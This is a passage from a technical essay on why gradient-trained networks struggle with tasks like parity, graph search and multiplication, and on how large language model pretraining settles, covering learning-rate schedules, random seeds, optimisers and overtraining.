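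So a flat loss curve does not show that a run has stopped learning. But training for longer is not always practical. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of bits, with an exponent that rose with the number of hidden positions, and the trend got worse on larger problems. A long run is enough when three positions are hidden, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits when half of all positions are.

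### The cycle task

Parity is an artificial problem, but ordinary reasoning includes problems that resemble it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) looked at chains of deductions, in which "a implies b" and "b implies c" give "a implies c". If we draw each statement as an arrow between two points, checking whether a implies z means checking whether a path leads from a to z.

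A transformer got more than 80% of such questions right on random graphs with 24 points and 24 arrows after about 2,000 training steps. It seems to have used shortcuts, such as guessing that points with many arrows are connected. Abbe and colleagues therefore designed a task without shortcuts. The graph is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each, and the model has to tell whether two marked points are connected. In the single ring, the marked points lie on opposite sides. Every point has the same number of arrows, and any n − 1 arrows look statistically the same in both cases, so a model has to combine at least n arrows to do better than chance.

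Transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters trained on 512 new examples per step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. At n = 7, or only 14 points, the smallest model had not learned the task after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples.

Abbe and colleagues define a task's "globality degree" as the number of input tokens that a model must combine to get any useful clue about the answer, given that it already knows how often each token occurs. The degree is at least n for the cycle task, and it is k for parity over k positions when k is at most half the number of bits. They conjecture that a transformer trained from random parameters can learn a task efficiently only if the degree stays fixed as the task grows, and that it can always begin to learn a task that meets this condition. They call the obstacle posed by a growing degree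 the "globality barrier".

They proved part of the conjecture for one version of the cycle task, in which the graph is a single ring two thirds of the time and three smaller rings otherwise. A model that always answers "one ring" is therefore right 67% of the time. As n grows, training does not meaningfully improve on 67% for transformers whose size, number of training steps and other settings grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The proof assumes either limited numerical precision or noise in the gradients. It also assumes random starting parameters, so it does not cover a model that has already learned related skills.

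### Why majority votes should be easier

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, claim a similar barrier for a much simpler rule, the majority vote of a hidden set of bits that makes up a fixed share of the input. They say that gradient-based training of any model of this general type gets stuck at a squared error close to 1, the error of always outputting zero. They report no experiments and propose no remedy.

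The claim is almost certainly wrong as stated. If half the bits count, the majority of all the bits matches the majority of the hidden half about 75% of the time, and a model that outputs half the overall vote has a squared error of about 0.75. The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that requires about half of the possible hidden sets to have a majority of +1 for a given input. But if 60 of 100 bits are +1, about 99% of the possible hidden halves have a majority of +1.

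Majority is useful mainly as a contrast to parity. Each hidden bit correlates with the label on its own, so gradient descent has a slope to follow, and identifying some of the hidden bits predicts the label better than identifying none. By Abbe and colleagues' criterion, majority should be learnable.

### Whether larger models learn to search

Researchers at Purdue, New York University and elsewhere directly tested whether more parameters help. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), they gave small transformers a start point, a goal and a list of one-way links between points. The model had to name the next point on a route to the goal. Choosing the next step in a simple proof requires the same ability.

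The training examples mattered a lot. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and models trained on these did badly when it was five steps away. The researchers then generated graphs in which short and long searches were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer model trained on these graphs solved almost every new problem. For each point, the model stored the set of points that could be reached from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double with every layer.

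This remedy worked only on small graphs. As graphs grew, a smaller share of runs learned the task, though the runs differed only in their random starting parameters. The researchers also fixed the graph size at 31 points and varied the size of the model. Larger models were quicker to reach what the paper calls a local minimum, at a loss near 1, which is about as uncertain as choosing between two or three points. But they did not clearly need less training to get from there to the correct solution. Since some runs did reach that solution, the "local minimum" may have been only a long plateau.

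Models still struggled on larger graphs when they were allowed to write down their search, although they could learn to continue a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backtracks. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn this, but each example took more compute, which cancelled the gain. The researchers concluded that scale alone would probably not produce reliable search, but said that much larger models might behave differently. That is a serious reservation, because all of their models were tiny compared with commercial ones.

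### The middle digits of a product

Long multiplication gives a cleaner comparison, because the same network both fails and succeeds at it. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the last digit depends only on 1 × 5. The fourth digit from the right depends on four products, 1 × 5 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48, plus a carry of 1 from the previous column. The total is 49, so the digit is 9. Because the carry depends on the earlier columns, ten products can affect this digit, and an error of 1 in the total makes it wrong.

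In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with digits in reverse order. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and later the third-to-last. The loss on the other four digits stopped falling. The model got about 81% of all digits right but less than 1% of complete answers. Training it nearly five times as long did not help, and a 12-layer model did no better.

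The small network learned the task with either of two changes to its training. In one, Bai and colleagues included the written steps of the calculation in the examples, then removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The finished model got 100% of new problems right without writing any steps. In the other, they left the examples unchanged and added a second penalty, which trained the network to predict the running total for each column (49 in the example above). This model got 99% right.

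In the successful network, the first layer stored products of digit pairs and the second retrieved the relevant ones. The ordinary network had the capacity to do this but never learned to. The result is one of the best demonstrations that training can stop well above the lowest loss a network can reach. It is weaker evidence that size doesn't help, because Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% on multiplication. If that model's training was comparable, size or pretraining helped considerably.

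*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the digits in a single line. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of the calculation involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This shows that the difficulty depends on the format as well as the task, though the person who chose the grid already knew how long multiplication works.

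### Shortcuts in next-token training

In the tasks so far, training gave the model too little to learn from. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where the model learns an easier way to lower the loss. Several paths lead outwards from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Working backwards from the goal involves no choices, because each point has only one predecessor.

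During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where its own predictions would have been wrong. This practice is called teacher forcing. Once the model has been given the first point on the right path, it can find each later point by looking up which link leads on from the previous one, without needing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

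Only the first step requires planning, and by then training on the rest of the path no longer helps the model learn to plan. Suppose, as a made-up example, that finding the first step takes five operations in sequence, with ten candidates for each. That makes 100,000 possible sequences. If only the fully correct one predicts the first step, getting four of the five operations right does not lower the loss.

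The models learned the shortcut almost perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a wrong first point, the models followed the path from that point to its end. On new graphs with d paths, they were right about one time in d, the same as guessing. Mamba, a network design quite different from the transformer, failed in the same way, so the failure is not specific to transformers.

These models fitted all 200,000 training examples perfectly, presumably by memorising the first steps, but failed on new graphs of the same shape. The result resembles the bad global minima that Liu and colleagues produced in 2019, except that these models reached theirs through ordinary training.

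Training the model to write the path backwards, from goal to start, solved the problem, because every step was then a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models could not fit the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also calls this method inconsistent, but accepts it as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

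### Supervised steps

Several of these remedies replace a problem that gives no partial credit with a series of smaller ones that do. For parity, the model can learn to write the running result after each hidden position. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the hidden bits, written as +1 or −1, the steps are

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃, …

and the last one is the answer. Each step depends on at most two earlier tokens. With 10 hidden positions out of 20, the model no longer faces one choice among 184,756 sets. It faces ten choices, each among at most 20 positions, and each has its own label. Transformers learn this version easily, according to Abbe and colleagues.

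Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2017. They trained a network to take several pictures of sloping lines and output whether the number sloping one way was odd or even. The network learned much more slowly when they trained it only on the final answer than when they also labelled the slope of each line, and with enough pictures, training only on the final answer made no progress. The labels for individual lines made the gradients much less noisy.

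In both examples, someone who knew how to solve the problem supplied the steps. The running results for parity even reveal which positions are hidden. The person who wrote the labels has already done the search, which is no easier than before.

This also explains why some scratchpads, where a model writes its intermediate steps, help and others do not. Abbe and colleagues extended their theorem to show that a transformer still fails on the cycle task when it can write anything before answering but receives feedback only on the final answer. The extra space lets the model compute more, but at the start of training nothing indicates what to write there.

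A transformer does much better when it is trained to write the right steps in a scratchpad. For the cycle task, it can start at one of the marked points and list each point it visits on a walk around the ring. Choosing the next point requires only a few tokens of the input, and the transformer then learns the task on much larger rings. But it may also learn the length of the walk. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on walks of 6 steps, and it failed on walks of 12 in graphs with the same number of points.

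To fix this, they used what they call an inductive scratchpad, in which each new step depends only on the question and the previous step. The model could then repeat the same rule for more steps than in training. It handled the longer walks, and models trained on parity with up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits. For addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18.

### How much this explains about reasoning in writing

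Models that write out their reasoning do much better on long problems, as they did on the logic grid puzzles. Written steps can let the model do more computation, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token but can write as many tokens as it needs. Abbe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with a long enough scratchpad, a transformer can in principle compute anything an ordinary program can compute in polynomial time. Written steps can also make a skill easier to learn.

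The multiplication experiment separates the two effects. The finished model wrote no steps, so the extra computation cannot explain its success. The written steps must therefore have helped the training.

Pretraining text contains many worked solutions, in textbooks, forums and code, so a language model rarely has to discover a method from questions and final answers alone. This is probably a large part of why models learn to reason in writing, although none of these small experiments tested this on web text.

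It explains less about reinforcement learning, in which the reward may depend only on the final answer. That resembles the scratchpad without supervised steps, which failed, except that a pretrained model already writes sensible steps some of the time. If one attempt in a hundred is right, training has correct answers to reward, but if only one in a billion is right, it will almost never have any. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn to search a tree through reinforcement learning. The tree is hidden at first and the model discovers it by exploring, so the environment supplies information along the way.

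The failures in this section are therefore less likely to limit language models on problems where people have already written down the steps to a solution. On other problems, training may still face a jump like the one in learning parity. A model can sometimes avoid that jump, for instance by writing a short program that finds the hidden positions with Gaussian elimination instead of learning them by gradient descent.

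### Tangled representations

A network could also reach the lowest possible loss and still be badly organised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that gradient descent tends to produce such networks. They call a network's internal representation "fractured" if it stores one idea as several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" if changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. They compare such representations to spaghetti code, which may run correctly but is hard to extend.

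Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took the coordinates of a point and returned its colour. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose which to keep, and the software randomly changed the networks behind those pictures to produce the next 15. The networks grew over the generations. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and one line of breeding eventually produced a picture of a skull.

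Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers, then trained a copy, starting from random parameters, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical. The network's only inputs are coordinates, so one can also draw each unit's output as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the units show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

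The difference also appeared when they changed one parameter at a time. Changing some of the evolved network's parameters opened the mouth or closed an eye, and the result was still a skull. In the copy, changing any parameter distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The results were similar for two other pictures and for networks made of ReLUs. They also tried to train a network with the evolved wiring, before its conversion into layers, and gradient descent could not reproduce the picture at all. This failure is closer to the usual meaning of getting stuck, since the evolved parameters were a solution for that wiring.

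For large models, the evidence is only suggestive and comes from their behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. A model that stored each skill once should be able to use it in both cases.

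There are good reasons to doubt that we can learn much about language models from the skull network. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training may have hidden the fracture without repairing it, which is possible but hard to test from behaviour. They also accept that more data might lead a network to unify its knowledge. The skull network learned one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded it for learning that skulls are symmetrical. A network that had to draw a million different skulls could save a lot of capacity by learning the symmetry once.

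Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary method had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image and produced networks much more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the difference comes from the fixed target and from the people who evolved the originals, who chose pictures without a target and tended to like symmetry.

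Follow-up work in 2026 has made the original contrast less sharp. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), gradient descent can find orderly solutions for Picbreeder images, but only in networks within a narrow range of depth and number of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures instead of people. One run produced a rough skull that, unlike the copy trained by gradient descent, stayed mostly intact when single parameters were changed, but it had no separate controls for features such as the eyes or mouth. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) revisits another of the original pictures, a butterfly. The network trained to copy it has irregular internal patterns that do not follow the shape of the wings. All of this work uses small networks that draw pictures, so it is not yet known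 whether large language models have the same fault.

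## 2022 to 2026: where the training of a large language model comes to rest

In the 2010s, researchers usually trained image classifiers until they fitted every example, and could then ask what kind of minimum the classifiers had reached. The developer of a large language model instead decides in advance how many tokens to train on, lowers the learning rate on a schedule, and stops when the tokens run out, while the loss is still falling. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, training on unlimited text would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by another 0.075.

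Even very long runs end while the model is still improving. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers had saved checkpoints (copies of the parameters) throughout training. The model's benchmark scores were still rising after 3 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

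The older theory also assumed much larger networks and much less data. Its proofs require at least as many units in a layer as there are training examples, while Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each parameter. A language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it cannot memorise much of it, and its loss on each new batch is close to its loss on unseen text. The global minimum of its training loss is therefore not near zero, whereas the classifiers' was.

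Memorisation returns if developers repeat the text often enough. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 passes over a dataset one-fortieth the size given by the Chinchilla ratio. Its loss on held-out text fell to a low of 4.015 on the sixteenth pass and rose from then on.

### Curvature during pretraining

At a local minimum, the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, checked this at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. They averaged over many batches, because the curvature on a single batch looks more negative than it is on the whole dataset. The smallest curvature was typically negative, so by the strict definition these models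 were typically not at local minima. After warmup, though, the size of this negative curvature was typically less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature.

The downward curves do not extend far. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the curvature is 200 in the steepest direction and −10 in the most negative one. If curvature were constant, each step would multiply the distance travelled in the negative direction by 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1, or by about 14,000 over 100 steps. When Cai and colleagues simulated training on such a fixed-curvature approximation, it diverged at every learning rate, while the real run stayed stable. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) had found similar small negative curvatures in networks trained well past the point where they stopped improving, and concluded that detail on this scale mattered little for performance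 on new data.

Large positive curvatures matter more, because they limit the learning rate. In a valley with curvature k, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate h multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − hk, so if hk is above 2, the steps overshoot by more each time. Noise and Adam's adjustments change the exact limit, which Cai and colleagues estimated by simulation. At many checkpoints, the learning rate was close to this limit. After a large enough cut in the rate, the run moved well inside the limit and stayed there.

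### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compared the landscape of pretraining to a deep valley with a river along its floor. Their simplest example is

L(x, y) = γx²/2 − y

where γ is large. Changing x climbs one of the steep walls, and increasing y follows the river gently downhill. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) gives a version with a winding river, (y − sin x)² − αx. If α is positive, neither example has a lowest point, and the loss falls for as long as training follows the river. The loss on real text cannot fall forever, but a run that ends after a fixed number of tokens may still be a long way upstream.

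Noise in the gradients makes training bounce between the walls. Wen, Li and colleagues proved that, for a straight river, this bouncing raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. Progress along the river is also proportional to the learning rate. Suppose two runs start at a loss of 4. In the fast run, the river descends by 0.001 per step and bouncing keeps the loss 0.1 above it. The slow run uses a tenth of the learning rate, so both numbers are ten times smaller. After 50 steps, the fast run has a loss of 4.05 and the slow run about 4.00. After 1,000 steps, the fast run is at 3.10 and the slow run at 3.91. If the fast run then cuts its learning rate to a tenth, its loss soon drops to about 3.01.

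Wen, Li and colleagues suggest that text produces such a valley because some tokens are nearly certain from the context and others are open. They tested this on an invented language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the best setting, the total curvature for a city is 1 − Σp², where the p are the probabilities of the names. If 99% of residents are called Ken and 1% have another name, the curvature is about 0.02. If ten names are equally common, it is 0.9, about 45 times as sharp. A model would then learn facts mostly by moving along the river, and would learn how to spread probability over open choices mostly on the walls.

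They then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on sentences about these cities. Lowering the learning rate helped more on cities with varied names, and on the predictable cities it gave a slightly higher loss than keeping the rate high. The correlation between the benefit and the variety of names was only 0.39, so variety explains part of the effect at best.

### Schedules and averaged checkpoints

The picture accounts for the odd loss curve of a schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. During the constant phase, the loss is higher than with the usual cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout. During the decay, the loss drops sharply, often ending below that of the cosine schedule. Wen, Li and colleagues also predicted that a run could raise the rate again after the drop and continue, since the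 decay phase makes progress along the river too. On models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, a single run of this kind produced checkpoints at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens whose losses were at most 0.006 above those of separate cosine runs. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) also found that the cosine schedule matched or did worse than a straight-line decay when both had well-chosen learning rates.

If training bounces between the walls of a valley, the midpoint between two checkpoints should be closer to the river at the bottom than either checkpoint is. Wen, Li and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate, then measured the loss along the straight line between its checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end. In a second run, which lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell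 smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

Developers can therefore average checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate. *WSM* (2025) derives the weighted average that approximately reproduces a given decay schedule, and cites industrial models whose developers have used averaging. The success of averaging supports the picture, though averaging would also help in any noisy descent into a bowl. A more specific test is to update the model only along the steep directions or only along the flat ones. According to *AMUSE* (2026), earlier experiments found that updates restricted to the steepest directions did not lower the training loss, while updates in the remaining directions still did.

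The theory is less secure than the predictions. It assumes a one-dimensional river, and the proof for noisy training assumes that the river is straight and the noise pushes only towards the walls. The theory also leaves out loss spikes, brief jumps in the loss that are common at high learning rates. When one run began its decay just after a spike, its final loss was 0.02 higher.

Even if the picture is right, it describes only the valley a run is in. A different starting point might lead to a valley with a lower river, so repeated runs are useful.

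### Repeated runs with different random seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used the same recipe to train ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the text. Each model trained for 143,000 steps on roughly 300 billion tokens. On the tests where the models beat guessing, final accuracy was consistent across seeds in all but two of the 50 runs. Those two, both with 410 million parameters, were also the only runs with loss spikes, so their training had visibly gone wrong.

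The loss itself varies even less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.008 when both the starting parameters and the data order changed, and 0.007 to 0.008 when only one of them did. As with Kaplan and colleagues' models, such a small spread makes it unlikely that runs get stuck at random.

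But runs with nearly equal losses often give different answers. In the PolyPythias runs, agreement on multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the questions had four equally popular options, two models would choose the same answer about 63% of the time. Averaging the predictions of several models also lowers the loss, which would not happen if they all made the same errors.

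The differences between models trained with different random seeds may shrink as the models get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models gave to each token. The models became more similar early in training and then diverged. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models' predictions agreed most for frequent words.

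Benchmark scores can still be unstable for models that developers would consider small but useful. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly even when only the starting parameters changed, although perplexity was fairly stable.

### Skills that only some seeds learn

Part of this variation comes from skills that a model either has or lacks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that mostly failed and those that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could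 see a sudden jump in performance when a run happened to land in the successful cluster.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure based on the loss. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and his colleagues had blamed for apparent jumps, therefore does not explain the clusters. In a test closer to practice, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with questions in the style of MMLU. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or more. Guessing would score 25%, so the failed copies mainly lacked the ability to answer in the required format.

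The PolyPythias models show the same thing without any resetting. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned earlier on average, though the exact time depended on the seed.

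The skill appeared abruptly, along with changes in attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. To test whether attention was the obstacle, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before a model learned the skill and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 attention heads with those from the next checkpoint. This change alone recovered most of the improvement.

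They then trained small transformers on a task in which each output bit is the parity of 3 hidden bits out of 16. The loss stayed on long plateaus and fell suddenly whenever the model found the positions for another output bit. When they biased its attention towards the right positions, it learned almost immediately. This connects the parity plateaus to training on ordinary text, where a small model can finish pretraining while still on the plateau for a particular skill, even though its average loss looks normal. Larger models usually leave such plateaus sooner, so for the skills tested, small models seem to be delayed rather than permanently stuck.

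### Equal loss and unequal skill

Researchers who know the entropy of the training text can check directly how close a run comes to the global minimum. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* by generating the text themselves, some of it from simple grammars and some from an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. Their models predicted hidden words within a sentence instead of the next token. The lowest possible loss was 3.196 for one grammar and 1.865 for the language model's text. Losses approached these values as the models grew and trained for longer, so gradient descent had no serious trouble with bad local minima on this simplified text.

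Models with almost the same pretraining loss could differ in how useful they were for other tasks. After the loss had levelled off, further training still improved accuracy on related classification tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues deliberately made a model less useful for other tasks by adding a training objective that left its pretraining loss the same.

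Networks with the same outputs can have different internal features, as the two skull networks did. In these experiments, models at flatter minima did better, and Liu, Xie and colleagues proved that the noise in gradient descent favours flatter minima once the loss is as low as possible. The old objection to flatness as a complete explanation still applies, because one can change a network's sharpness without changing its outputs. Liu, Xie and colleagues also could not reach the lowest possible loss on real text, where differences in loss are usually large enough to matter more than flatness.

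### Whether better optimisers reach a lower loss

If AdamW, the standard variant of Adam for language models, regularly stopped at poor solutions, a better optimiser should reach a clearly lower loss with the same network and text. The best-known alternative is Muon. Each layer of a transformer contains large tables of parameters, and Muon updates each table as a unit. It averages the table's recent gradients and rescales the result so that the update is about equally strong in every independent direction. If the averaged gradient had strengths of 100 and 1 in two directions, Muon would use roughly equal strengths for both. In a river valley, this should help the parameters move along the river, where the slope is weak.

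Many papers report that new optimisers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed that much of this speedup came from badly chosen settings for AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. They tuned each of 11 optimisers separately and compared them on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, measuring speed by how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

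After this tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup from Muon and similar methods shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, adding 10% more text to 193 billion training tokens would lower the loss of a model that size by about 0.005, comparable to the difference between runs with different random seeds. The average score on ten benchmarks was 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon.

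Wen, Hall and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but later results at larger scale do not support this. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion (8 billion active) trained on 1 trillion. Its advantage grew with the batch size. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports a variant that, at 1.2 billion parameters, reached Muon's final loss up to 1.33 times as fast.

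The ranking of methods is not settled either. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that two others, AdEMAMix and MARS, performed best at 720 million parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size, because both methods reduce noise, which is a bigger problem in small batches.

All these methods use approximations to the curvature that take little compute. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) asked how much a nearly exact method would gain. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in steep ones, but it can fail where the curvature is negative. The Gauss-Newton method keeps only the part of the Hessian whose curvature cannot be negative. To avoid storing this enormous matrix,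 Abreu and colleagues replaced the network at each step with a linear approximation, used Muon to minimise a quadratic approximation of its loss, and then moved the real parameters towards the result.

Gauss-Newton trained a model with 150 million parameters to a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. SOAP, which uses curvature within each layer, needed 292 steps, and Muon needed about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. But each Gauss-Newton step used a batch of 240 million tokens, so the run used 13 billion in total, over four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of this size.

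When every method trained on the same 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton did about as well as SOAP with batches of up to 4 million tokens and better with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, it reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW had reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens. Better use of curvature can therefore save many steps, which would let developers spread a run over more machines and finish sooner, but it did not lead to a lower loss than ordinary small batches.

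This is weaker evidence about the lowest reachable loss. Abreu and colleagues used Muon inside their method and expected that running Muon directly on the real network with small batches would always do at least as well, so their experiment was not designed to find a deeper valley. Wen, Hall and colleagues give better evidence that the optimisers are heading for similar losses. Their three best methods reached about the same loss after long training. The relation between training loss and loss on new text was also roughly the same for all optimisers.

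Models trained with different optimisers can reach similar losses through different solutions. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that different optimisers leave different patterns in a model's parameters and internal activity. A model also forgot less in later training if that training used the same optimiser as pretraining. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they produce, although it offers its examples as thought experiments. So far, better optimisers have mostly reached similar losses sooner, and it is still unclear how much the differences between their solutions matter for reasoning.

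### Long training and later changes

Developers rarely use a base model as it is, so a low pretraining loss is only useful if the benefit remains after later training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. They call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the drops are small.

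The checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. They then added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of each model. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it, and beyond a certain point the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text.

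Sharper curvature could produce this pattern, because the same change to the parameters would then raise the original loss by more. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the pattern to a rise in sharpness, which it relates to the learning rate. This is plausible because the stability limit allows training to enter regions of sharper curvature when the learning rate is lower.

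The type of schedule also affects further pretraining. Wen, Li and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using either a cosine or a warmup-stable-decay schedule, and then trained them on 50 billion more. The warmup-stable-decay models, which had spent less time at low learning rates, ended with a lower loss, even though both kinds had about the same loss after the first 50 billion tokens.

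Several studies have found ways to reduce the damage. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models with 60 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. A higher peak learning rate made them less sensitive to fine-tuning, and so did an optimiser designed to find flat regions. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) changed the fine-tuning instead, by mixing in some of the original text or switching gradually from the old task to the new one. Both changes reduced the damage, so the damage depends partly on how abruptly developers change the training.

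Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller OLMo model showed the problem at about 2,500. If the problem depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would show it at around 17 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on well over that. But the problem may not depend on the ratio, and Alibaba may have avoided it with a different schedule or gentler fine-tuning.

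Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network that has trained on a long series of tasks becomes slower to learn new ones. Overtrained models show nearly the opposite, since they learn new material readily but forget the old. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained small models, some with as few as 5 million parameters, on a cycle of languages and measured how well they then learned Vietnamese. The results were noisy because they depended heavily on the last language before the test, and English was the best preparation. Ordinary pretraining mixes languages and topics throughout and uses far larger models, so it may not have this problem at all.

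## 2024 to 2025: reports of a slowdown and the turn to reinforcement learning

Each of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. For almost two years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI released nothing clearly larger. In November 2024, news organisations reported that companies were disappointed with the next generation of models they were training.

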